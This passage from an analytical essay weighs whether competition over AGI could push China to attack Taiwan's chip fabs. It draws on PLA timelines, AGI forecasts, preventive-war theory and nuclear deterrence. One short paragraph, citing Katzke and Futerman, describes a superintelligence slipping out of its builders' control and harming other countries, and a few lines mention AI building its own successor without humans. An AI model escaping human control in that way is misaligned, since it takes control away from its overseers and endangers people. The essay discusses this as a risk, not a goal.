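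The Department of Defense lists three things the PLA wants to be able to do by 2027: win a war over Taiwan at an acceptable cost, even if the United States intervenes; make the United States hold back through the strength of its nuclear and other forces; and discourage other countries from taking advantage of the war. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, calls 2027 a "waypoint to a waypoint", because the PLA has further goals for 2035 and 2049.

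The public version of the 2027 goal includes "intelligentization", the PLA's word for bringing AI into its weapons and command systems. The PLA wants AI to process battlefield information and find weak points in American forces. It could pursue these uses without expecting AGI.

### What American officials expect now

In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) assessed that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed date for unification. It expects them to weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. The report's section on Taiwan mentions chips only as something a war would disrupt.

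Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that this contradicts a common interpretation of Burns's statement, though it agrees with what Burns actually said. The Washington Times (2026) objected that the assessment minimised the threat from China. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, also suggests a greater threat than the assessment does. It lists 13 indicators of whether Xi will invade, 11 of which favour acting soon. But this count is a poor guide, because one serious obstacle, such as an unready army, could outweigh all the other indicators.

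The Pentagon's December 2025 report seems more pessimistic, concluding that Chinese leaders expect the PLA to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The two assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon was describing what the PLA would be able to do and the intelligence agencies were describing what Chinese leaders intended. Much of the Pentagon's information also ends in late 2024 or early 2025, according to Erickson, so it misses some of the disruption from Xi's purge of the armed forces.

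By October 2026 that purge had left only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials told Reuters an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They thought the PLA was behind schedule and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government. One official said 2028 would become "pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won again. The officials spoke anonymously, but their view fits the public intelligence assessment.

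The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also treats the elections as important. Its November 2026 report warned that the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years. If Beijing concluded that it couldn't achieve unification politically, it might restrict shipping or blockade the island, according to Jiji Press' *中国、対日圧力を多角化*. The commission gives less weight to the purge, finding that the PLA was still making steady progress towards its 2027 milestone, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October that his forces were still working towards 2027 too, but as a deadline for their own preparations, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

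If the anonymous officials are right, a war is unlikely to start before 2028. With an R of three years, fabs captured in 2028 would produce nothing useful until 2031.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters define it differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 30% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human help by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). This milestone is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, since both care most about AI that can take over AI research.

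In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weakly general system would have to pass a Turing test, in which it persuades judges that it is human, and do well on a few other tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The general system would have to pass a harder Turing test and also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, a task that has little to do with winning a race for superintelligence.

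*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

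Suppose China attacks in early 2028, R is three years and S runs out at the end of 2034. Capture would then help only if AGI came between 2031 and 2034. Clark's date of 2028 is too early, and the experts' date of 2050 is too late. Metaculus's date of 2032 falls within that span, but it wouldn't if SMIC met its 2030 target.

Aschenbrenner's own date weakens the capture version. If China invaded in 2027 and AGI arrived the same year, the "eerie convergence" he noticed, the fabs would still be closed when the race ended, so they would be less likely to be worth capturing. His date doesn't help the denial version much either, because the laboratories would probably have enough chips to get through the year. A cut-off might still matter if the decisive step was superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner expects to come a year or two after AGI and to take a great deal of compute.

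His date has held up better than many critics expected, though it still looks early. In August 2024 Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating complex work such as AI research by 2060. He also argued that language models couldn't reason, partly because their best score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, was 43%, compared with an average of 84% for people. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of the puzzles (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*).

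But near the end of 2026 AI still can't do the whole job of an AI researcher. In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's own target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028, and it could easily slip. Even if OpenAI meets it, Aschenbrenner will have been a few months too optimistic.

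Kannegieter argues more convincingly that believing in a near date is dangerous. If leaders think a contest for survival will end within a few years, he writes, they can justify almost anything to win it. Ten more years would give them time to build trust and make AI safer. A mistaken belief that AGI was four years away could therefore cause a war that a correct forecast would have prevented.

### If the war comes first

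China and Taiwan could also go to war before either Washington or Beijing takes AGI seriously. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters usually ignore this possibility or, as in "AI 2027", assume that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. This made some sense when many forecasters expected AI to take off around 2027, because there was little time for an unrelated war to come first. Since then, some of the scenario's forecasters have moved their median date for superintelligence into the 2030s.

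The post gives reasons for a war that have nothing to do with AI. Chinese leaders may want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. Xi, who was 72 when the post appeared, may also want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. At the time, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author, who admits to not being an expert on China, thought 22% was a bit high and bet against it.

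These numbers are rough because Manifold's users bet play money, but they show how much the dates overlap. They imply that if 2027 passes without an invasion, there is still a 19% chance of one in 2028 or 2029. If the risk stayed at that level until October 2032, when Metaculus's users expect the first general AI system, it would add up to about 40%.

AI would play no part in causing such a war, but the war could still change who reaches AGI first. If the fabs survived, Beijing might bargain for access to them. A peace settlement could require Washington to loosen its export controls, or even to let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. American leaders who didn't expect AGI might agree too easily, because they would see a new market for American companies and overlook that the concession could decide the race.

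Leaders could also start to take AGI seriously during the war. According to the post, they would then probably attack each other's fabs and data centres and run secret AI projects with little time for safety research. If both sides did enough damage, they might delay AGI for everyone.

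## Would a lead in AI be decisive enough to justify a war?

Even a leader who took AGI seriously and had the timing right would have reason to attack only if losing the race seemed so damaging, and war so likely to prevent that loss, that fighting a nuclear-armed rival looked less dangerous.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Wars are wasteful, so two governments that can foresee roughly how one would end should both prefer to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that they can't rely on a bargain while power is shifting between them. The rising side may sincerely offer generous terms, but nothing will force it to keep them once it is stronger.

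Suppose two countries share a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. A war in the first year would cost each side 10 and give the winner everything from both years. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning now, so by attacking it can expect

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.

If the declining country waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 20%. A war would then be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to it, and the rising country wouldn't have to offer it more than that. Even if the rising country gave up all of the first year's yield, the declining country would get 110 in peace, which is less than it expects from attacking now.

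Both countries would do better with a deal that gave the declining country 100 in the first year and 35 in the second. But in the second year the rising country could cut the 35 to 10, and its rival would gain nothing by fighting. The declining country foresees this, so it attacks in the first year. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, it could count on 40 in the second year and would keep the peace. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, fast shifts in power are generally dangerous because no concession made today can make up for them.

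Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers start major wars when they are still strong but expect a deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that new railways and a larger army would make Russia unbeatable by about 1917. Historians disagree about how much this fear explains the war, but German leaders certainly discussed it.

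A decisive advantage in AI would be an extreme case of a shift in power, because the loser's chance of winning any later war would fall to almost nothing, perhaps within a year or two. This is why Aschenbrenner's deal, in which America gets superintelligence first and then promises to leave China alone, is so hard to make believable. But unlike a typical declining power, China has been catching up with America economically and militarily for decades. To go to war for this reason, its leaders would have to expect AI to outweigh those gains.

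### How likely is a preventive attack over AGI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AGI and identifies four variables that determine how tempting an attack will be. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes them from a later version that RAND published. The table shows when each variable makes an attack more likely and what it would mean for a Chinese attack on TSMC, which needs separate treatment because TSMC belongs to neither rival.

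| Variable | When it makes an attack likelier | A Chinese attack on TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly, with lasting gains for whoever is first | Depends on how powerful American AI would become |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites | The fabs are vulnerable, but American companies would keep the chips they already have |
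| What an attack would cost | Leaders expect to avoid a general war | Very high if America joined the war, and high even if it didn't |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | Leaders expect the rival to attack them, or to make intolerable demands, once it is stronger | The dispute over Taiwan already gives both sides something to fight about |

Burdette and Demelash give most weight to the shift in power. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that has fallen behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to panic. They also think America could make an attack less useful by distributing AGI development across many hardened data centres. That would do little to protect the chip supply, because the data centres would still need processors from Taiwan.

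They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They base this judgement on three scenarios and the theory of preventive war, because there is no record of how states behave around AGI. It still seems reasonable, because a leader would have to expect a large shift in power, a successful attack, tolerable losses and a hostile future all at once.

More surprisingly, they also think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is likelier than an attack to prevent one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this conclusion. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do and might already have better weapons because of it, whereas a country without it would have to guess at its capabilities.

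If America reached AGI first, it would be the more likely attacker, and its targets would be Chinese data centres or SMIC's plants. It would also have a stronger motive to keep TSMC out of Chinese hands, which supports the protection version more than the denial version. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A Chinese official could find that recommendation alarming, even though an exercise falls well short of a plan.

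The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a country with a monopoly would attack a rival to keep it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and Truman resisted calls for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before it could test a weapon, and decided against it. In both cases the United States let a hostile country get a weapon that could destroy American cities.

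### Does racing make war likely?

People who want America to race for superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that China would have good reason to stop an American project by force if it expected the project to leave it defenceless. The paper names fabs as well as data centres among the likely targets.

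In their view, America could avoid a serious risk of war only if China didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, couldn't detect the project, or thought it might still win. The first case would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. That leaves the third case, a close race that America might lose.

China has less reason to attack if it has a fair chance of winning the AI race, so export controls that left it hopelessly behind would increase both America's lead and the danger of war.

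One objection is that attacking an American project could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might expect a limited strike not to escalate, especially if they used cyberattacks or conventional weapons. That expectation is more plausible for strikes on Taiwan than for strikes on American soil.

Katzke and Futerman's paper gives people who believe in a decisive advantage a strong reason to worry about war. It doesn't show that war is likely, because its conclusion is only as probable as its assumptions. Burdette and Demelash can therefore be right that the overall probability of war is low, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about what would happen if leaders on both sides believed in a decisive advantage.

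Katzke and Futerman also point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the country that built it if its builders lost control. They think loss of control is most likely when capabilities grow extremely fast, which is also when a decisive advantage is most likely. American superintelligence might then harm China even if nobody in Washington intended it.

### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

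A lead in AI would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors, drones and interceptors could do this. Others argue that people can't know the limits of what a much more intelligent system could do. In a discussion of the forum post *National Security Is Not International Security*, one participant notes that Homo habilis, an early human ancestor, could not have brought down an F-35 fighter. By the same reasoning, our failure to see how an AI would find every submarine is weak evidence that it couldn't.

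Fearon replies to such claims in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He calls the unlimited version of the argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence could do anything that physics allows, he writes, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He thinks it is more useful to ask what superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it couldn't predict which attack route a general would choose by tossing a coin, or whether a complicated one-off operation would succeed.

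To escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. If there were 200 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% it would succeed 82% of the time, leaving nearly one chance in five that a surviving weapon could hit a city.

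Real failures wouldn't be independent, because one software fault could spare dozens of weapons. But Fearon mainly argues that the attacker couldn't know the percentages, since it can't rehearse the strike against a real enemy. The defender could also add decoys cheaply. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the readings from so many sensors in time.

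Cyberattacks might disable the command system instead. Fearon thinks countries could prevent this by isolating the system more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the system only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Missile defence looks even less promising to Fearon. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the country could put them in a large lake. Fearon credits a colleague with suggesting Lake Qinghai for China, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Superior for the United States.

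Fearon's case is strongest against the idea that an attacker could be confident of success, and a leader who is only fairly confident risks losing several cities. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also argues that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralize the other side's weapons before that side noticed and intervened. IAPS expects that an AI takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, but allows that a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could surprise it.

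Time is also the weak point in Fearon's argument. His conclusion applies to a country with "well-postured nuclear forces", and some of his remedies, such as new submarines, take years to build. China's arsenal is growing quickly but still much smaller than America's. If superintelligence arrived within months of the first warning, China might have to rely on measures it could take at once, such as dispersing its launchers and putting them on higher alert. Those would make an American first strike harder but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

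### From a clever machine to a stronger army

Even without the nuclear question, a country would need time to turn its AI into military power. In Fearon's example, a country with a brilliant new design for drone swarms would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions among people who disagree, and teach soldiers to use the drones. Britain invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany made the best use of it at the start of the Second.

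CNAS likewise argues that AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country that had it would need to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which in some cases might not work at all. Billions of automated engineers would probably also speed up the factories and training, as believers in a fast takeoff can argue, but constructing buildings, making machine tools and obtaining raw materials would still take time.

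A country that is behind in AI could copy the leader's technology. Soviet spies obtained enough of the Nagasaki bomb's design for the Soviet Union to build a close copy in 1949. Until then, America gained less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. The Soviets consolidated their hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin while they had no bomb of their own. America had only a few dozen bombs for much of that time, so this isn't a perfect test, but it shows that a country can have a terrifying new weapon and still be unable to dictate terms. Dan Hendrycks, who told Lawfare that superintelligence could bring "a strategic monopoly on power", also said that nobody should assume either America or China will have a substantial lead.

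A preventive attack on Taiwan's fabs makes sense only if AI progress is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough to interrupt. If progress is slow, the country behind can copy and adapt, so it has little reason to attack. If progress is very fast, an attack comes too late, particularly one on TSMC, which might not slow the leading laboratories until almost a year afterward.

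AI could also change the balance around Taiwan without being decisive. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outlast a stronger rival. This protects a country from conquest but gives less protection to places that matter less to it. According to an interview by Rodriguez, America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet America still has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russians care about most.

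America couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed China, however good American AI was, but AI might make it much better at sinking a fleet sent to invade Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to move in the open. A Chinese leader who agreed might want to invade before Taiwan became too hard to take. AI would then influence the war's timing even if nobody believed it gave a decisive advantage, and TSMC's fabs would not be a factor. Fearon also warns that China might get better targeting first and use it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

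### When would war be worth it?

The earlier comparison of a war's gain and cost left out China's other reasons for wanting Taiwan. Call their value U, reduced for the chance that the invasion fails. As before, L is the harm to China if America gains a decisive advantage, and C is the cost of the war, including the risk that it turns nuclear. If America's chance of that advantage is q₀ without a war and q₁ with one, war is better than doing nothing only if

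(q₀ − q₁) × L + U > C.

Take L = 100, U = 10 and C = 25. Without AI, China would not attack, because 10 is less than 25. If the war cut America's chance by 0.1, the left side would be 0.1 × 100 + 10 = 20, and China still wouldn't attack. If it cut the chance by 0.2, the left side would be 30, and war would pay. The smallest cut that could justify war is

(C − U) / L,

which is 0.15 here. The next table shows how this threshold moves.

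| Assumption | L | U | C | The cut must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 10 | 25 | 0.15 |
| American dominance would be twice as bad | 200 | 10 | 25 | 0.075 |
| Taiwan is worth twice as much for other reasons | 100 | 20 | 25 | 0.05 |
| The risk of nuclear war is higher | 100 | 10 | 35 | 0.25 |
| China only bombs the fabs and doesn't take the island | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0.25 |

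A fairly small change in the believed risk of nuclear war could produce the fourth row. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 200 and the other losses from fighting total 15, C is 25 at a 5% risk of nuclear war and 35 at a 10% risk. The last row keeps C the same for comparison, though C would probably be lower for bombing the fabs than for an invasion.

L matters only through the war's effect on the odds, so a large L alone doesn't settle the question. If the war led Washington to put the country's existing chips into one superintelligence project, the odds with a war (q₁) could even be higher than the odds without one (q₀), and a larger L would then be a reason to keep the peace.

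Fearon's argument matters here because a war can't cut America's chance of gaining a decisive lead by more than q₀, the chance without a war. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 60% chance that America will build superintelligence first. A comment on Delaney's essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that this would be decisive below 10%. On that estimate, q₀ is less than 6%, so with the original numbers even a war that removed the danger completely wouldn't be worth it. If the war only halved America's chance of being first, the leader would have to think superintelligence more than 50% likely to be decisive for the war to be worth it.

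Taiwan's other attractions have the opposite effect. If U were 24 and C still 25, a cut of just over 0.01 would tip the decision. But a recession or an election in Taipei could tip it too, so it would be misleading to call the result a war over chips.

The inequality also compares war only with doing nothing. A leader who can wait a year may learn that AI is progressing slowly, or that the PLA is better prepared than before. War can therefore be better than never acting but worse than waiting, unless the chance to act is about to disappear.

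### Whose numbers?

Leaders would have to base this calculation on their own beliefs, because none of the numbers in it are known. OpenAI describes the technical uncertainty as deep enough to allow incompatible views of how AI will affect security. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller stresses that a country might attack because it feared an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time may be a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments have to guess how far their rivals have got.

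RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises asked participants to recommend a government response to a sudden advance in AI. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. People probably recommend aggression more easily in an exercise with no real casualties, but the comparison between participants is still informative.

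Leaders can also be badly wrong. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries first, as RAND describes in an earlier study. In 2003 they invaded Iraq, largely over weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. A war over chip plants could begin with a similar mistake about a secret American AI project.

Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Keeping leaders ignorant about powerful AI seems reckless, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, convincing them of its importance could make an attack more likely. Advisers could partly resolve this by also telling leaders about the obstacles. A leader who hears both that AGI is near and how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear power has much less reason to attack than one who hears only that AGI is near.

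### Cheaper ways to avoid losing

Even if war would leave China better off than doing nothing, a less effective option such as sabotage might be better still. Suppose sabotage would cut America's chance by 0.1 and cause China losses of 2. With L = 100, China would end up 8 better off than if it did nothing. A war that cut the chance by 0.2 would leave China only 5 better off, after subtracting 25 for the losses from war and adding 10 for Taiwan.

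Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. Iran soon replaced them, so a saboteur would probably have to attack repeatedly. Mueller points out that it can be hard to prove who carried out a covert attack, which makes retaliation less likely and sabotage more tempting.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter countries from making a bid for dominance. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that a country that doesn't expect its project to be sabotaged has little reason to slow down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the approach because it relies on threats of preventive war, and proposes restraint, mutual assurances and resilience instead. These criticisms apply mainly to sabotage as a public threat,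 and China could still use sabotage quietly to gain time.

China could also make its nuclear forces harder to destroy. This would make a decisive American advantage less likely and protect China against the worst use of one, though it wouldn't slow American AI. It would be expensive and might provoke an arms race, as Fearon admits, but it would cost far less than a war and wouldn't require guessing when AGI will arrive. China could also protect itself by stealing AGI, since a copy would end the American monopoly. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and the same advice applies to Beijing if the United States does.

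Bargaining would be easiest if each side could check that the other was keeping its word. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. If the perceived benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry, even when both would be better off slowing down together. If the risk looks larger, cooperation becomes more stable. Neither country can attack the other in the model, but believing that being first is worth the risk also makes a preventive attack tempting.

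Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think that both countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other to. They argue that inspectors could enforce an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the wider economy. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue nearly the opposite about AI in general. They say that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. The American industry in 2026 supports Vaynman and Volpe, because its most advanced projects belong to companies that train new models and serve millions of customers on the same kinds of chips. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS, but inspections would be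 much harder to arrange.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States could, without an agreement, make its AI industry more resilient, so that conflict over AI becomes less tempting, and prepare defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down. For chips, it would mean having enough processors, memory and packaging outside Taiwan that destroying TSMC's plants there would barely change America's prospects. In the inequality, q₁ would then be almost the same as q₀, and China would have only its older reasons for wanting the island.

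## Do Chinese leaders think AGI is a race that one side wins?

Whether fear of American AI could lead China to attack Taiwan depends on what a few people in Beijing believe, above all Xi Jinping. American officials often assume that he sees AI as they do. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". According to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race to justify building more power plants and regulating AI companies less.

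"China" in such remarks can mean the top leadership, the ministries, the PLA or the founders of AI companies. These groups don't all want the same thing, and a founder who wants to build AGI has no authority to order an invasion.

### What it means to race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to get there before anyone else. Wanting a strong AI industry isn't enough. Countries also compete over economic growth, but that isn't usually called a race because it has no finish line. A race to AGI ends when one country gains a decisive advantage.

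People who want their country to race usually believe that AGI is near and decisive, that their country's security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show how such a person sees the choice. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

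To a leader who thought the second country to reach AGI could soon catch up, being second might be worth 2.5 instead of 0. Racing alone might be worth only 2.5 instead of 4, because the lead wouldn't last and hurrying has drawbacks. That leader would do better not to race, whatever the other country did. So Xi's choice depends more on whether he thinks coming second would be a disaster than on whether he thinks AI is important, which he obviously does.

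### Xi and the Politburo

Xi said in 2018 that AI would have a profound effect on the economy, society and international politics. ChinaTalk's April 2025 essay *An anon asks the question* quotes this in a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doesn't. The Believer's best evidence about the leadership is that in spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many tasks.

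A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the Politburo's phrase in the second sense, in contrast to specialised AI. It added that the technology was still in its early stages. The Party often uses such articles to tell officials how to read an announcement, so the Politburo probably saw AGI as neither near nor decisive, although ChatGPT had already been out for a few months and its members must have heard talk of machines as clever as humans.

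In April 2025 Xi held a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting at which experts lecture the leadership and Xi gives instructions. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new industrial transformation, but did not mention AGI, according to a newsletter article reposted by Personal Learnings. He told officials to use the "new whole-nation system", the Party's name for concentrating the state's resources on one goal, and to break China's dependence on foreign high-end chips. He applied the phrase to AI as a whole, and told officials to put applications first. His remarks therefore don't necessarily contradict ChinaTalk's essay, which had concluded three weeks earlier that there was no sign of any whole-nation effort to reach AGI.

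Xi's fullest public statement on AI is his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he never mentioned AGI or superintelligence. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed, but he did not predict when any kind of AI would arrive. Most of the speech was about economic growth, open source, help for poorer countries and keeping AI under human control.

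Xi also compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all spread from country to country over decades. None of them let the country that invented it disarm all the others within a year or two, which suggests that Xi doesn't expect AI to do so either. But he has often blamed China's weakness in the nineteenth century on missing earlier industrial revolutions, and Britain's steamships helped it defeat China in the Opium Wars. He may think that falling behind in AI would be ruinous in the long run, even if he doesn't expect anyone to win outright by 2030.

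Other leaders have been more explicit about not racing. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's science commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy for a foreign audience.

### Ministries and planners

The ministries have to turn the leadership's phrases into budgets and targets, so their documents are less vague. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan. The plan sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices in areas such as industry and public services: above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Under the plan, success means that most factories, hospitals and offices use AI, and the 2027 date is unrelated to AGI.

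The Party took the same approach in its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry, and list robots and other embodied AI among the industries of the future, along with nuclear fusion and 6G. The strongest language is about chips and a few other technologies, for which the Party wants "extraordinary measures". China might want these measures to help it win a race to AGI, but it might also want them just to withstand American sanctions.

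Ministries that mention AGI have put little money into it. After the Politburo's 2023 announcement, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of a funding round, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programmes, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic found that the details were mostly about healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

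The Bank of China promised much more in January 2025: 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. Every major ministry and the country's leading AI companies attended the announcement, where the bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security. But $28 billion a year is far less than the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on their Stargate data centres, and the bank spread it over chips, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials.

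Some Chinese officials may be pursuing AGI in a way that American observers don't recognise. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have described state support for AI that learns through a robot's body, including a large simulation of society in Wuhan. *Embodied Intelligence*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss about CSET's reports, presents this as a possible Chinese path to AGI. If officials are taking that path, the lack of enormous clusters is weaker evidence against a Chinese pursuit of AGI than ChinaTalk's Skeptic thinks. But robots also suit the AI Plus plan, and a ministry that only wanted better factories would fund much of the same research.

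The official text that comes closest to describing a race is by Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In the People's Daily in February 2025, he wrote that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong" and was a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He treated powerful AI as fairly near and very important to the balance of power. But his laboratory depends on state money, and he didn't claim that whoever came first would win for good.

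### The PLA and its scholars

Chinese military writers come closest to calling AI decisive, but they mean that a lead in AI decides battles, whereas Aschenbrenner means that it makes the leader unbeatable for ever. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". PLA theorists write about "intelligence dominance" much as air forces write about command of the air. An air force that controls the sky has a huge advantage in a war, but it has to win control again in the next one.

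In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania described how some PLA thinkers expected machines to make decisions too quickly for people to keep up with a battle. They borrowed the word "singularity" from writers on superintelligence, but used it to describe the speed of combat, not a machine that outthinks everyone at everything.

The PLA's AI purchases are even more ordinary. A 2021 CSET study examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and defence companies awarded in 2020. They were buying autonomous vehicles, software for analysing intelligence and tools for predicting when equipment would break. Sam Bresnick's 2024 review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI, also for CSET, found that Chinese experts worried about poor data, weak communications and whether commanders could trust the systems. Officers with such doubts are unlikely to tell Xi that an American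 company could defeat the PLA with next year's model. But both studies predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and the PLA keeps its most sensitive plans secret.

### Company founders

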